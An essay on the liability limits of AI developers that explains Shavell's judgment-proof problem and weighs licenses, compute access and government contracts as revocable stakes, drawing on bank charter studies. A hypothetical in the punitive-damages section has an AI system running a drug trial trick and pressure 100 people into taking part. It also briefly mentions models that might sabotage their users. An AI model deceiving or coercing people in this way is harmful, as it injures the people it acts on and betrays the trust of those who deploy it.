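# Licenses, compute access and government contracts as stakes for AI developers that could not pay for a catastrophe

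## Why fines and damages stop working above a firm's value

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since September 2023 it has published a safety framework with its own rules for judging when a model has become dangerous and what precautions to take then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers, among other things, models that could help someone build a biological weapon and models that might sabotage the people who rely on them. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and as a "living document". The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company publishes each new version with a log of changes, and it published nine versions in under three years.

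Most of the revisions were small, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training a model that crossed a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It adopted a more flexible policy instead, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The company still promises to delay its most capable models in some situations, such as when it has clear evidence that nobody else is close behind.

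Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in his own name, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much.

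Even if Anthropic reasoned correctly, outsiders would find it hard to rely on a promise to pause. Such a promise matters only when pausing is expensive, which is also when the company has the most reason to rewrite it. Outsiders can learn something about a company's intentions from rules it can amend itself, but not what it will do under pressure. They would therefore like the company to have something at stake that someone else can decide to take away.

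Fines and damages start to fail as deterrents when they exceed what a company is worth. A court can order a company to pay damages to the people it has harmed, and a regulator can fine it. In principle, a company that expects to pay for every harm it causes will weigh those harms as if they were its own, so no other penalty is needed. Weil (2024) defends roughly this view for AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, and most of the argument is sound for harms of ordinary size, which a company can pay for.

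### Limited liability and the judgment-proof firm

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the value of their shares, but victims and creditors normally cannot take their houses or savings. If a court awards more than the company has, the company goes bankrupt, and the victims divide what there is and bear the rest of the loss themselves. The most that a firm and its shareholders can lose in money, the monetary ceiling, is therefore roughly the whole value of the firm.

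*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell, analyzes how this ceiling affects behavior. "Judgment-proof" is the legal term for a party that cannot pay in full for the harm it has caused. The paper's central result is that a party that can lose at most its assets treats any larger liability as if it equaled those assets. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to fear causing $100,000 of harm than causing $30,000.

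The model behind this takes two lines. Let x be the cost of the care a party takes, p(x) the probability of an accident (which falls as care rises), h the harm if the accident happens, and y the party's assets. Society does best when the party picks the x that minimizes

x + p(x)h

but a party that must pay for whatever harm it causes never pays more than it has, so it minimizes

x + p(x)min(y, h)

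When a party's assets (y) are smaller than the harm it could cause (h), each extra dollar spent on care saves the party less than it saves society as a whole, so the party spends too little. The fewer assets it has, the less it spends, and in the 1986 version of the model, a party with low enough assets takes no care at all.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives a numerical example. A person with $100,000 does something that has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the expected liability is only $1,000 because the person can pay at most $100,000. Suppose a $500 precaution would cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.9%. It would prevent $1,000 of harm on average, so it is worth buying, but it would reduce the person's expected liability by only $100. If the harm were $10,000,000, the precaution would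 prevent $10,000 of harm on average but still save the person only $100, because harm beyond what they can pay does not increase their liability.

Limited assets affect whether people take on a risky activity, as well as how much care they take. The same person will go ahead with the activity if it brings in $3,000, even though it costs other people $10,000 on average. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

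The argument so far assumes strict liability, under which a party pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take due care. If a court would count the $500 precaution as due care, buying it removes the whole $1,000 of expected liability, so the person buys it. Shavell showed that under negligence, some parties take proper care even though their assets are less than the harm they could cause. This would also reduce the problem for AI developers if courts could say what due care is, but Weil doubts they could. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so a court would probably hold developers to the established practices of the time, which may be far from enough.

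### How high the ceiling is

Shavell's examples involve people and companies of modest means, but the leading AI developers no longer have modest means. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and reports of its value at the close ranged from $1.3 trillion to $1.8 trillion, a difference that matters little here. The lowest figure comes from Bhuiyan (2026), *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the value at roughly $1.75 trillion. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026) put it at $1.8 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that people have a right to but do not yet hold.

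Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares the possible harm to two past disasters. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Neither figure is a forecast of the harm AI will do, but Friedman argues that an AI system could help bring about something worse than either disaster. Anthropic's framework uses a COVID-19-scale event to define its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

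On paper, Anthropic could pay for Hurricane Katrina fourteen times over, but the pandemic's cost comes to about nine times the company's value. Apple, the world's most valuable company at $5.1 trillion, could not cover a third of that cost, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia together, at about $12.5 trillion, could not cover all of it.

For a disaster on the scale of a bad hurricane such as Katrina, fines and damages should work on the largest developers about as well as they work on any other giant company. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether frontier developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, which is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could and that many of the startups plausibly could not. Anthropic, then valued at around $60 billion, was a doubtful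 case. It no longer is, because $20 billion is a little over 1% of its value at the close of its first day of trading. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the share sale alone raised about $81 billion.

The judgment-proof problem survives at the top of the range, among harms that run to many trillions. Take a safety program that costs $5 billion and lowers the chance of a COVID-scale disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. It would save the United States $16 billion on average, more than three times its cost. The owners of a company worth $1.75 trillion, even if they expected to lose every cent of it in such a disaster, would save $1.75 billion. Going by liability alone they should turn the program down. (They may well have other reasons to pay for it.)

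The most that victims could collect is also less than the most that shareholders could lose. A firm's market value is the price investors put on it as an operating business, including its expected future profits, rather than the cash it holds. Stan gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.2 billion for the first half of 2026 and its losses as $104 billion over nine months, much of that from a one-off charge. Trout adds that the assets of such startups are mostly algorithms, brand, know-how and staff who are free to leave, and that little of this keeps its value in a bankruptcy. The share price would presumably collapse on the news of a catastrophe, long before any court ruled. Shareholders could therefore lose the full $1.75 trillion, which is the loss that matters for deterrence, while victims collected a small part of it.

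Weil notes that a large enough catastrophe might leave no working legal system to enforce a judgment. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, observes that governments, like firms, are judgment-proof against risks to human existence.

### Attempts to raise the ceiling

Several writers have proposed solutions that keep money at stake. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models, so a developer with neither an insurer nor enough capital could not release its model. Friedman would make the other frontier developers jointly pay any damages the responsible one could not, each in proportion to how risky its own business is.

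Insurance and industry-wide pooling would both raise the amount a developer could pay in damages, but that amount would still be limited. If Trout is right about the insurance market, a policy would add something like $20 billion, which was large relative to Anthropic's value in early 2025 but is small relative to its value now. Pooling would add more, up to the combined value of the industry, but damages on the scale of a pandemic could still exceed that.

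Weil proposes making a company pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, while it can still afford to. If an AI system running a drug trial tricked and pressured 100 people into taking part, and each suffered $100,000 of harm, ordinary damages would come to $10 million. If the jury also found that releasing the system had carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion, so the court would add $20 million in punitive damages for each victim.

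In theory, punitive damages after a near miss get around the limit of a firm's value, because the charge is for the risk and never has to match the harm. Weil concedes that the scheme fails if catastrophes are likely to arrive without smaller accidents first, and that American courts now reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Trout objected in 2024 that juries would be guessing at the probabilities, and that a developer might decide it was safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety research.

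### Something other than money

Shavell had already listed remedies that do not depend on what the injurer can pay. One was criminal punishment, since fear of prison might make a party take care when the risk of losing its assets would not. Another was direct regulation, which would make safety steps a condition of engaging in the activity.

Trout (2025) argues that the standard model wrongly assumes a firm cares only about the money it has today. The model leaves out future profits, privileges the firm would lose in bankruptcy, and everything people want besides money. Trout's intuition is that the heads of OpenAI and xAI, two of Anthropic's competitors, would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident. That is not evidence, but it is a reason to ask what else such a company would hate to lose.

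To make a commitment believable, a party can give someone else the power to take something away from it if it breaks the commitment. The thing it could lose is the stake, which the economist Oliver Williamson called a hostage. The holder is the person or body that can take the stake away, and the trigger is the event that allows the holder to do so. When a tenant leaves a deposit, the deposit is the stake, the landlord is the holder, and damage to the apartment is the trigger. For an AI developer, the trigger could be an actual harm or, much earlier, the breach of a safety rule, and the earlier trigger is the one that matters for catastrophes.

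A deposit is money, and a deposit large enough to match a pandemic is more than any developer has. A non-monetary stake is a permission, a supply or an eligibility that somebody can withdraw:

- **A license.** Shavell's utility needs a regulator's permission to run its reactor, and the regulator can order the reactor shut. A government could likewise require a license to train or release powerful models, and suspend it.
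- **Access to compute**, meaning the chips and data-center capacity that developers use to train and run models. A cloud company that rents this capacity to a developer could stop renting it.
- **Eligibility for government contracts.** A defense ministry could refuse to buy from a developer that had broken its safety rules. Friedman suggests something close to this, cutting off government grants to firms whose disasters the rest of the industry has to pay for.

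Licenses, compute access and government contracts may work no better than fines, because a company that loses its license may lose no more than its whole value, which a large enough fine would also have taken. Whoever holds these stakes must also be willing to use them against a company that many customers, and perhaps the holder itself, depend on. And the developer must be able to trust the holder not to use the same power to extract favors unrelated to safety.

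## Does losing a permission cost more than losing money?

A tempting argument for licenses runs as follows:

1. Damages and fines stop at what a company is worth.
2. A permission to operate is not money.
3. A company that loses its permission to operate can lose its whole business.
4. So a threat to withdraw the permission escapes the limit on damages and fines.

The conclusion does not follow, even though everything leading up to it is roughly true.

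A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. But most of a frontier developer's worth lies in future profits, which it will earn only if governments let it operate and suppliers sell it computing power. Investors know this, and companies selling shares have to disclose such risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon, which has designated the company a supply-chain risk, could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. Investors who bought shares after reading that warning took the risk into account in the price they paid.

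A firm cannot hand a permission over to a victim the way it can hand over money. The permission is still worth the profit it makes possible, and the firm's value already includes that amount.

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion needs a license to do business. If a regulator revokes the license, the shareholders lose at most $1 trillion. If a court instead awards $20 trillion to the victims of a disaster, the firm goes bankrupt and the shareholders lose $1 trillion. If both happen, they still lose $1 trillion, because the bankruptcy has already wiped out their stake in the firm.

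Revocation would often cost AI developers less than losing the whole business. A company that sells mostly to private businesses could lose every government contract and keep most of its value. Losing a permission ends a business only if the whole business depends on that permission.

Bankruptcy and revocation do affect everyone else differently. Creditors usually want a bankrupt company to keep running because it is worth more that way, and the victims of a disaster might end up owning a share of it. Revoking the license would destroy much of what they could have collected. A regulator might still revoke it to prevent a second disaster, but the threat of revocation would not have given the owners any more reason to prevent the first.

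### Why prison gets past the limit

Prison does get past the limit on what a person can pay, and economists have worked out why. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, expressed every punishment as the amount of money that would hurt the offender equally, f, and wrote its cost to society as

f′ = b × f

In Becker's model, b is society's loss from a punishment divided by the offender's loss. For a fine, b is about zero, because somebody else receives what the offender loses. For prison, b is greater than 1, because taxpayers pay for guards and buildings on top of the prisoner's lost earnings and freedom. Becker concluded that courts should use fines wherever they can, but that they have to add prison or some other punishment when the harm is larger than the offender's resources.

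Shavell's *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (1985) built a theory of criminal law around this exception. His later textbook chapters, *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003), give four conditions that favor punishments other than fines: the offender has few assets, is likely to escape punishment, gains a lot from the act, and risks doing great harm. A developer tempted to skip a safety step could meet all four. Even a very large company meets the first, because its assets are small next to the cost of a pandemic.

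Shavell also argued that the state should take all of an offender's money before resorting to prison. Suppose someone with $30,000 faces a $20,000 fine and two years in prison. A $30,000 fine and perhaps one year in prison would deter that person equally well, and the public would pay for one less year of prison.

The prison term adds to the fine because the person's freedom was not part of the $30,000. A company cannot go to prison and has nothing to lose outside its business, so the share price already included the value of anything a regulator takes from it. For shareholders, revocation is a fine equal to the value of the license, except that nobody collects the money.

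A $300 billion fine moves $300 billion from shareholders to the public, while a revocation that costs shareholders the same amount gives the public nothing and leaves customers without the product. Competitors would offset some of the loss by serving those customers, hiring the staff and renting the chips. If the substitutes were good, b for a revoked license might be well below 1, but it might be well above 1 if hospitals and government agencies had built their systems on the company's models and could not switch quickly.

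Shavell (1987), in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, recommends threatening costly punishments in a way that means the state seldom has to carry them out. Suppose a prison term is as bad for the prisoner as losing $1,000, and costs society $1,500 in total, including the running of the prison. If courts imprison everyone who causes harm, society pays the $1,500 even when the act did more good than harm. If they imprison people only for acts that did more harm than good, the threat still deters everyone it can deter, and worthwhile acts go unpunished. The paper shows that courts with perfect information would never have to punish anyone.

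Real courts make mistakes, so they do punish people, and fear of being punished by mistake can deter people from doing useful things. In Shavell's example, a lost hiker stays out of an empty cabin with a telephone for fear of being charged with breaking in. Similarly, a developer whose regulator sometimes misreads safety tests might hold back a safe and useful model.

On this theory, revoking a license makes sense only once the firm cannot pay a larger fine. But after a disaster that costs more than the firm is worth, its shareholders have nothing left to lose, so revocation cannot punish them further. Licenses can do better than damages only if a regulator can act before the disaster.

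### Threatening the breach instead of the disaster

Suppose the firm worth $1,000 billion could cause a disaster costing $20,000 billion, and a $30 billion precaution would cut the chance of it by one percentage point. On average the precaution would prevent $200 billion of harm, so society would be better off if the firm took it.

Damages give the owners only a $10 billion reason to take the precaution, because they can lose at most $1,000 billion and the precaution would save them 1% of that. They therefore skip it. If the regulator then announces that it will revoke the license of any firm that causes a disaster, the owners will still skip the precaution, because a disaster would already have left them with nothing.

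But the regulator could instead require the precaution and revoke the license of a firm that skips it, whether or not anything goes wrong. If the owners think there is a 10% chance of this happening, skipping the precaution costs them $100 billion on average, over three times what it saves. In general, the threat works if

q × S > c

where q is the chance that the holder discovers the breach and acts on it, S is what the firm would lose, and c is what it saves by cheating. With S at $1,000 billion and c at $30 billion, q has to be above 3%. The firm also still faces damages if nobody notices the breach and a disaster follows, which brings the figure down to about 2%. The two losses add up in this case because the firm can suffer them in different circumstances: one if the regulator catches it, the other if the regulator does not.

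| Threat | Average cost to the firm of skipping the precaution | Does it pay $30 billion for the precaution? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damages after a disaster | $10 billion | No |
| Damages and revocation, both after a disaster | $10 billion | No |
| Revocation for the breach, 10% likely | $100 billion | Yes |
| Fine of $1,000 billion for the breach, 10% likely | $100 billion | Yes |
| Fine of $400 billion for the breach, 10% likely | $40 billion | Yes |
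| Suspension that costs 5% of the firm's value, 10% likely | $5 billion | No |

(The last four rows leave out damages.)

To deter the firm, a penalty for the breach only has to outweigh the cost of complying, which is a small fraction of what the firm is worth. A penalty for the disaster has to keep pace with the $20,000 billion harm, which is twenty times the firm's value. A regulator can therefore get around the monetary ceiling by penalizing the breach. A fine for the breach would deter the firm as well as the loss of a license worth the same amount, provided the firm could pay it.

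Shavell makes the same point about the assets a party needs. If an act has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm, a party must have $1,000 for damages to deter it properly. If the state charges for the act itself, the party needs only $100. The corresponding charge in the example is $200 billion, which the firm could in principle cover. If the regulator caught only one breach in ten, making the firm bear the full expected harm would require a charge of $2 trillion, which the firm could not pay. But any fine above $300 billion would make the precaution worth buying.

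The drawback of punishing a breach is that the state needs to know more. After an accident, a court can count the damage, but Shavell notes that a regulator has to judge how likely an act was to cause harm that may never happen. This is hard for AI, for the same reason that courts would struggle to say what counts as due care. If the rule requires the wrong precaution, the threat of punishment will make firms take it.

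A mild sanction may also be too weak, even when the rule is good. The suspension in the table costs the firm $50 billion, so it would deter the firm only if the chance of suspension were above 60%.

### What a license has over a large fine

If a fine for the breach would have the same effect, the case for licenses depends on practical matters, some of which are important.

A firm can be worth $1,000 billion without having anything like $300 billion in cash. A regulator could make the firm deposit the money in advance, but tying up $300 billion that could have earned 10% a year elsewhere would cost $30 billion a year (less any interest on the deposit), as much as the precaution itself. A government could also take its fine in shares, but it would then own much of the company it was supposed to regulate. The threat of losing a license puts the firm's future profits at risk without tying up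 its cash, and the firm can keep using the license in the meantime.

Legislatures also often cap fines, sometimes at a percentage of revenue. Suppose the firm in the example takes in $60 billion a year and the law caps fines at 5% of that. The largest fine is $3 billion, a tenth of the cost of the precaution, so the firm would do better to cheat and pay the fine even if it were certain to be caught. A cap on fines does not limit what a company loses when it loses its license.

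A license also leaves more room for error. Shavell warns against setting a penalty equal to what the wrongdoer gained. If somebody gains $1,000 from an act that does $1,000,000 of harm, and the court estimates the gain at $950, the act is still worth $50 to them. A regulator would have the same trouble estimating what a developer saved by running fewer safety tests. It would not need to be accurate if the developer stood to lose a license worth thirty times as much. (A very large fine would leave the same room for error, if the law allowed one.)

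Revoking a license also stops the activity. A company that pays a fine can go back to skipping the precaution if it thinks the fine was worth it. Becker noted that switching from fines to prison tends to reduce offenses for a while, because people cannot commit them in prison. A regulator that revokes a license to run a dangerous model gets a similar benefit, to the extent that the company obeys.

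The last difference is that some of the people who run the company want things that the share price does not reflect. Anthropic's founders are an example, going by Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. On going public, it was also to issue a single special share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no right to profits. In a revocation, founders who value that control would lose something that investors have not priced into the shares.

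It is hard to say how much the threat of revocation adds to the threat of bankruptcy. A court judgment large enough to bankrupt the company would probably also end the founders' control, since creditors would take over. But the technology might continue under new owners after a bankruptcy, whereas the company could not use it at all after a revocation. A founder who cares mainly about seeing the technology built might mind the revocation more.

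Professional managers may be more cautious than shareholders. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997) argued in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks* that managers' own dislike of risk can offset some of the owners' appetite for it. But Trout lists founders' overconfidence and optimism among the things that distort decisions in the AI industry. Founders who are sure that their models are safe will not expect to lose the license, however much they want to keep it.

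### Evidence from bank charters

The best evidence on whether firms are more careful when they have a valuable permission to lose comes from American banking. A bank needs a charter, or license to operate, and loses it if the bank fails. Economists call the profits a bank can expect from staying in business its charter value or franchise value. For most of the twentieth century, the law kept charters valuable by limiting competition, for example by stopping banks from expanding into other states.

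Banks also have their own version of the judgment-proof problem. The government insures deposits, so depositors have little reason to care what the bank does with their money. If a gamble pays off, the owners keep the profit, and if it fails, the deposit insurer takes much of the loss. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, write the owners' position at the moment when examiners check the bank's books as

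- A − B + C if assets A are at least as large as debts B
- 0 if they are not

where C is the value of the charter. Without C, owners with little of their own money in the bank gain from taking risks. With a large C, they have something to lose even if they have put in very little.

Keeley (1988), in *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking*, used this idea to explain why American banks got into trouble in the early 1980s after decades of calm. He hypothesized that new competition had made charters less valuable, and that banks responded by making riskier loans and holding less capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses). He tested this using data from 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Most later work starts from the version published under the same title, Keeley (1990).

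Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, extended the test to more than 100 bank holding companies over 1986–94, or 938 company-years. They compared each bank's market value with the book value of its assets, so a bank worth $520 million with $500 million of assets had a franchise worth $20 million. They measured risk by how much the bank's share price moved from week to week. On average, banks with less valuable franchises were riskier in every year except 1989, when the two groups were about equal. The pattern held in regressions that controlled for size and the local economy. Banks with more valuable franchises held more capital and diversified their loans better, though they were about as willing as the others to hold risky kinds of loan.

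Other researchers got less clear results, and some found that the pattern depended on the years they studied. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, suggested two reasons. A bank's market value is a poor measure of its charter's value because it includes the value of the government guarantee, which is worth most to risky banks. Bad loans also lower a bank's share price while raising its measured risk, so the two could be correlated even if no bank had considered its charter when choosing its risks.

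Gan avoided some of these problems by studying savings and loan associations, or thrifts, when the Texas property market collapsed in the 1980s. Oil prices fell sharply in 1986, a new tax law made property less attractive to investors, and office buildings in the region lost about 30% of their value in two years. The thrifts specialized in mortgages, so the crash wiped out their current profits through no choice of their own. Theory predicts that lenders in this position will be very cautious if they have good prospects, because they want to survive to benefit from them, and will take large risks if they have poor prospects, because they have little to lose. The thrifts behaved this way. Those with less valuable franchises were more likely to increase their risk, and the link between franchise value and caution became stronger than it had been before the crash. Any fixed flaw in the measurements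 should have affected both periods alike, so the change between them is better evidence than a simple correlation.

Later work also supports the first half of Keeley's account. Bisetti, Karolyi and Lewellen (2019), in *Deregulation, Market Structure, and the Demise of Old-School Banking*, measured deregulation in each state in a way that separated increased competition from new investment opportunities. They found that competition cut banks' profits and that banks responded by taking more risks.

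Furlong and Kwan followed 626 bank holding companies from 1986 to 2003, leaving out those that were insolvent or close to failure. They found that charter value clearly restrained risk in the early years, but the effect weakened later, even though charters had become much more valuable. Banks held far more capital by then, so they were in less danger of losing their charters and had less reason to limit risk to protect them. The same would apply to an AI developer that stands to lose a great deal but thinks the loss very unlikely.

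The bank studies support the claim that owners take care to protect profits they have not yet earned, so Shavell's "assets" should include those profits. The studies do not show that the threat of losing a license works better than the threat of a fine. The banks lost their charters by becoming insolvent, and that kind of trigger added nothing in the worked example. The value they were protecting was also part of what their shares were worth. Nobody has run the equivalent test on AI companies, whose mistakes could harm people who are neither lenders nor customers.

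Competition between developers seems to weaken the threat of losing a license. If several companies sell similar models at thin margins, each license is worth less. A government could make licenses more valuable by issuing fewer of them, but customers would then pay higher prices.

### Firms that the threat may not reach

The most obvious problem is a company with little left to lose. Suppose a developer's value has fallen to $20 billion and a precaution costs $3 billion. A 10% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $2 billion for the owners, so they skip the precaution. The chance would have to be above 15% for them to take it, and if the company's value fell below $3 billion, no threat to the company would be enough to persuade them. Furlong and Kwan describe something similar in banks. In their model, owners gain by running the bank down further once its capital falls below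 a certain level, and that level is lower when the charter is more valuable.

A company that loses money may still have a lot to lose. Gan's thrifts had all lost their current profits, and the ones with good prospects became more cautious. An AI developer that spends more than it earns, but whose investors expect enormous profits later, is in the same position as the thrifts with good prospects. However, those expectations could collapse quickly. The San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* makes a related point about the bank failures of 2023. The value of a bank's franchise can help protect it when interest rates change, but the protection is limited if depositors run. If a developer's investors suddenly lost confidence, the threat of losing its license would stop deterring it at about the time it was most tempted to cut corners.

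A company that expects to win before anyone can punish it is harder to deter. Suppose that skipping the precaution would also get the $1,000 billion firm to market sooner, giving it a 5% chance of a decisive lead over its competitors worth a further $5,000 billion. That chance is worth $250 billion on average, on top of the $30 billion saved. A 10% chance of revocation costs the firm only $100 billion on average, so it takes the risk. The chance of revocation would have to be above 28% to stop it. If the odds of a lead were 25% instead of 5%, even certain revocation would not be enough, because the expected gain would exceed the $1,000 billion the firm would lose. The threat of revocation can deter only temptations smaller than the license's value, so the ceiling applies here too. Trout lists an existential race for market share among the industry's distortions, which suggests that some developers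 may see things this way.

The threat of losing a permission deters only people who expect to have a future that the loss would affect. It doesn't deter a company about to close, or founders about to sell their shares and leave. Economists call this the last-period problem.

Shavell argues that the state should not punish someone whose gain is larger than the worst punishment available, because it would pay for the punishment and prevent nothing. His example is an act that does $1,000 of harm and gains the offender $200, when the harshest possible sentence is only as bad as losing $100. This would be the wrong lesson to apply to a developer racing for a lead, because revoking its license could still stop the release if the regulator acted before the company won, even if the threat of revocation had not deterred it.

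The third difficult case is a developer that belongs to a larger company with other businesses. Suppose a parent worth $4,000 billion has an AI division worth $500 billion. If victims can claim against the whole group, reducing the chance of disaster by one percentage point saves it an expected $40 billion, so it buys the $30 billion precaution without any threat to its license. Damages work better on such a company than on an independent developer. Revocation would cost the parent only the AI division, unless its other products depended on the same models.

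The parent can change this by putting the AI division into a separate subsidiary. Limited liability normally protects a parent company, like any other shareholder, from its subsidiary's debts. If the courts respected the separation, the group would stand to lose only $500 billion in damages. The precaution would then save it an expected $5 billion, and the group would skip it. A 10% chance of losing the license for the breach would add an expected loss of $50 billion and restore the reason to comply. So a license most increases the incentive to comply for groups structured to keep victims from reaching the parent's money. To put more than the division at stake, a regulator would have to be able to withdraw permissions from the parent's other businesses too.

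## Licenses to train, deploy or operate

A license is a conditional, revocable permission that a company needs for some activity. Milder rules can look similar. Under a registration rule, a company tells the government that it exists and what it is building. Under a disclosure duty, it publishes or reports certain facts, such as safety test results. Under a one-time approval, an official checks a product before it goes on sale. A company that breaks a registration or disclosure rule may be fined but can keep operating. After a one-time approval, the company has nothing more to lose on that product, so the approval gives it no reason to maintain its safeguards.

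A permission can serve as a continuing stake only if the company has to keep it, but the company need not have applied for it. A government could let anyone sell a model without prior approval while reserving the power to order it off the market. Every seller would then have something to lose from the first day.

Little law of either kind exists for AI. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, went through forty laws, standards and corporate policies and found only seven with a binding requirement for stopping an AI system or service. The US government has disclaimed licensing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving officials early access to new models, and it stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized a mandatory licensing or permitting requirement. (Later that month the government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models anyway.)

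### The parts of a license

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divided the making of a model into acquiring hardware, training and deployment, and suggested that a government could license each. Under this scheme, Microsoft, which supplied the hardware for training ChatGPT, would need a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith warned that licensing only deployment would miss earlier dangers, since a foreign government could steal a model from a badly protected data center before anyone had applied to release it. A deployment license might also miss internal use, where a company uses a model for its own research without selling it.

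A license can cover a single model or a whole company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for rules that apply to a company because of its annual spending on AI, rather than to a model because of the computing used to train it. OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the training threshold in a California bill. Companies could also dispute what counts as training, such as whether a failed run counts twice, and adjust their training to stay just under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose licensing or take a position on what the rules should require, but the choice between model and company affects how much a developer could lose with its license. Suppose one model accounts for a fifth of the value of the $1,000 billion firm in the earlier example.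 Losing that model's license would cost the firm $200 billion, so the chance of losing it would have to exceed 15% to make the $30 billion precaution worth buying. If the license covered the whole company, the chance would only have to exceed 3%.

The conditions are what the company must do to keep the license. Smith suggests secure facilities, controls on who can reach the weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model), tests at regular intervals, and monitoring after release. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an OpenAI proposal of the same name, points out that there is no agreed way to measure whether humans could lose control of a model, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. A regulator will struggle to revoke a license for breaching a condition that nobody can measure, so early licenses would probably have to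 rely on conditions that an inspector can check, such as whether the company ran the required tests and secured the weights.

Someone other than the company also has to find the breaches. Perez found that AI rules often leave the regulated company to decide whether it has broken them. Companies that signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice, for example, promise to hold back or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each company judges for itself whether the risks are unacceptable. Outside auditors would be better, but Khan notes that the companies would hire and pay them, and that hardly any qualified auditors exist yet. Khan thinks the government might do the auditing itself, since there are only about five frontier developers.

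The US Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give a license holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to take the license away, unless the breach was willful or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. This protects companies that make honest mistakes, but it can also weaken the threat of losing a license. Suppose an inspector has a 10% chance of noticing that a company skipped the $30 billion precaution, and the company can then keep its license by paying for the precaution late. Skipping it costs $3 billion on average, compared with $30 billion for taking it at the start, so the company skips it. The threat works only if the exception for willful breaches covers a company that knew the rule and ignored it.

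A suspension can be partial. A regulator might halt one kind of use, cut off some customers, or block the next model while the current one keeps running. This matters when hospitals or power companies rely on a model. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The terms for ending a suspension matter as much as those for starting one. Perez found that none of the forty instruments gives a complete account of when operation may resume. Without one, a company cannot tell what it must do to get its license back, and the regulator can ask for almost anything.

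Courts have to be able to review the decision. If the order is suspended during the appeal, a dangerous model may run for months, but if it takes effect at once, a mistaken regulator can do a lot of damage before losing in court. As a compromise for cases of imminent catastrophe, Anthropic (2026) suggested that an order take effect immediately but lapse after a set period unless a court upholds it.

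### Proposals for licensing

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, proposes the most complete licensing system, with three kinds of license. A developer would need one to train any model with more than 10^25 calculations. Cloud companies and data centers above a certain capacity would need another, and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need the third. An independent, bipartisan commission, funded by fees from the companies it regulated, would run the system, and a board of experts could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. The proposal does not set out how the commission would suspend or revoke a license, or how a company could appeal, so companies would have a lot to lose without knowing what would trigger the loss.

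Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* considered a similar set of licenses, for hardware and for creating and spreading frontier models, and concluded that, in short, a president could not introduce them without Congress. The closest existing authority was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that might in theory let a president allocate scarce chips only to companies that met licensing conditions. The memorandum, written before the Act's planned expiry in September 2025, called this use unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, and noted that no administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

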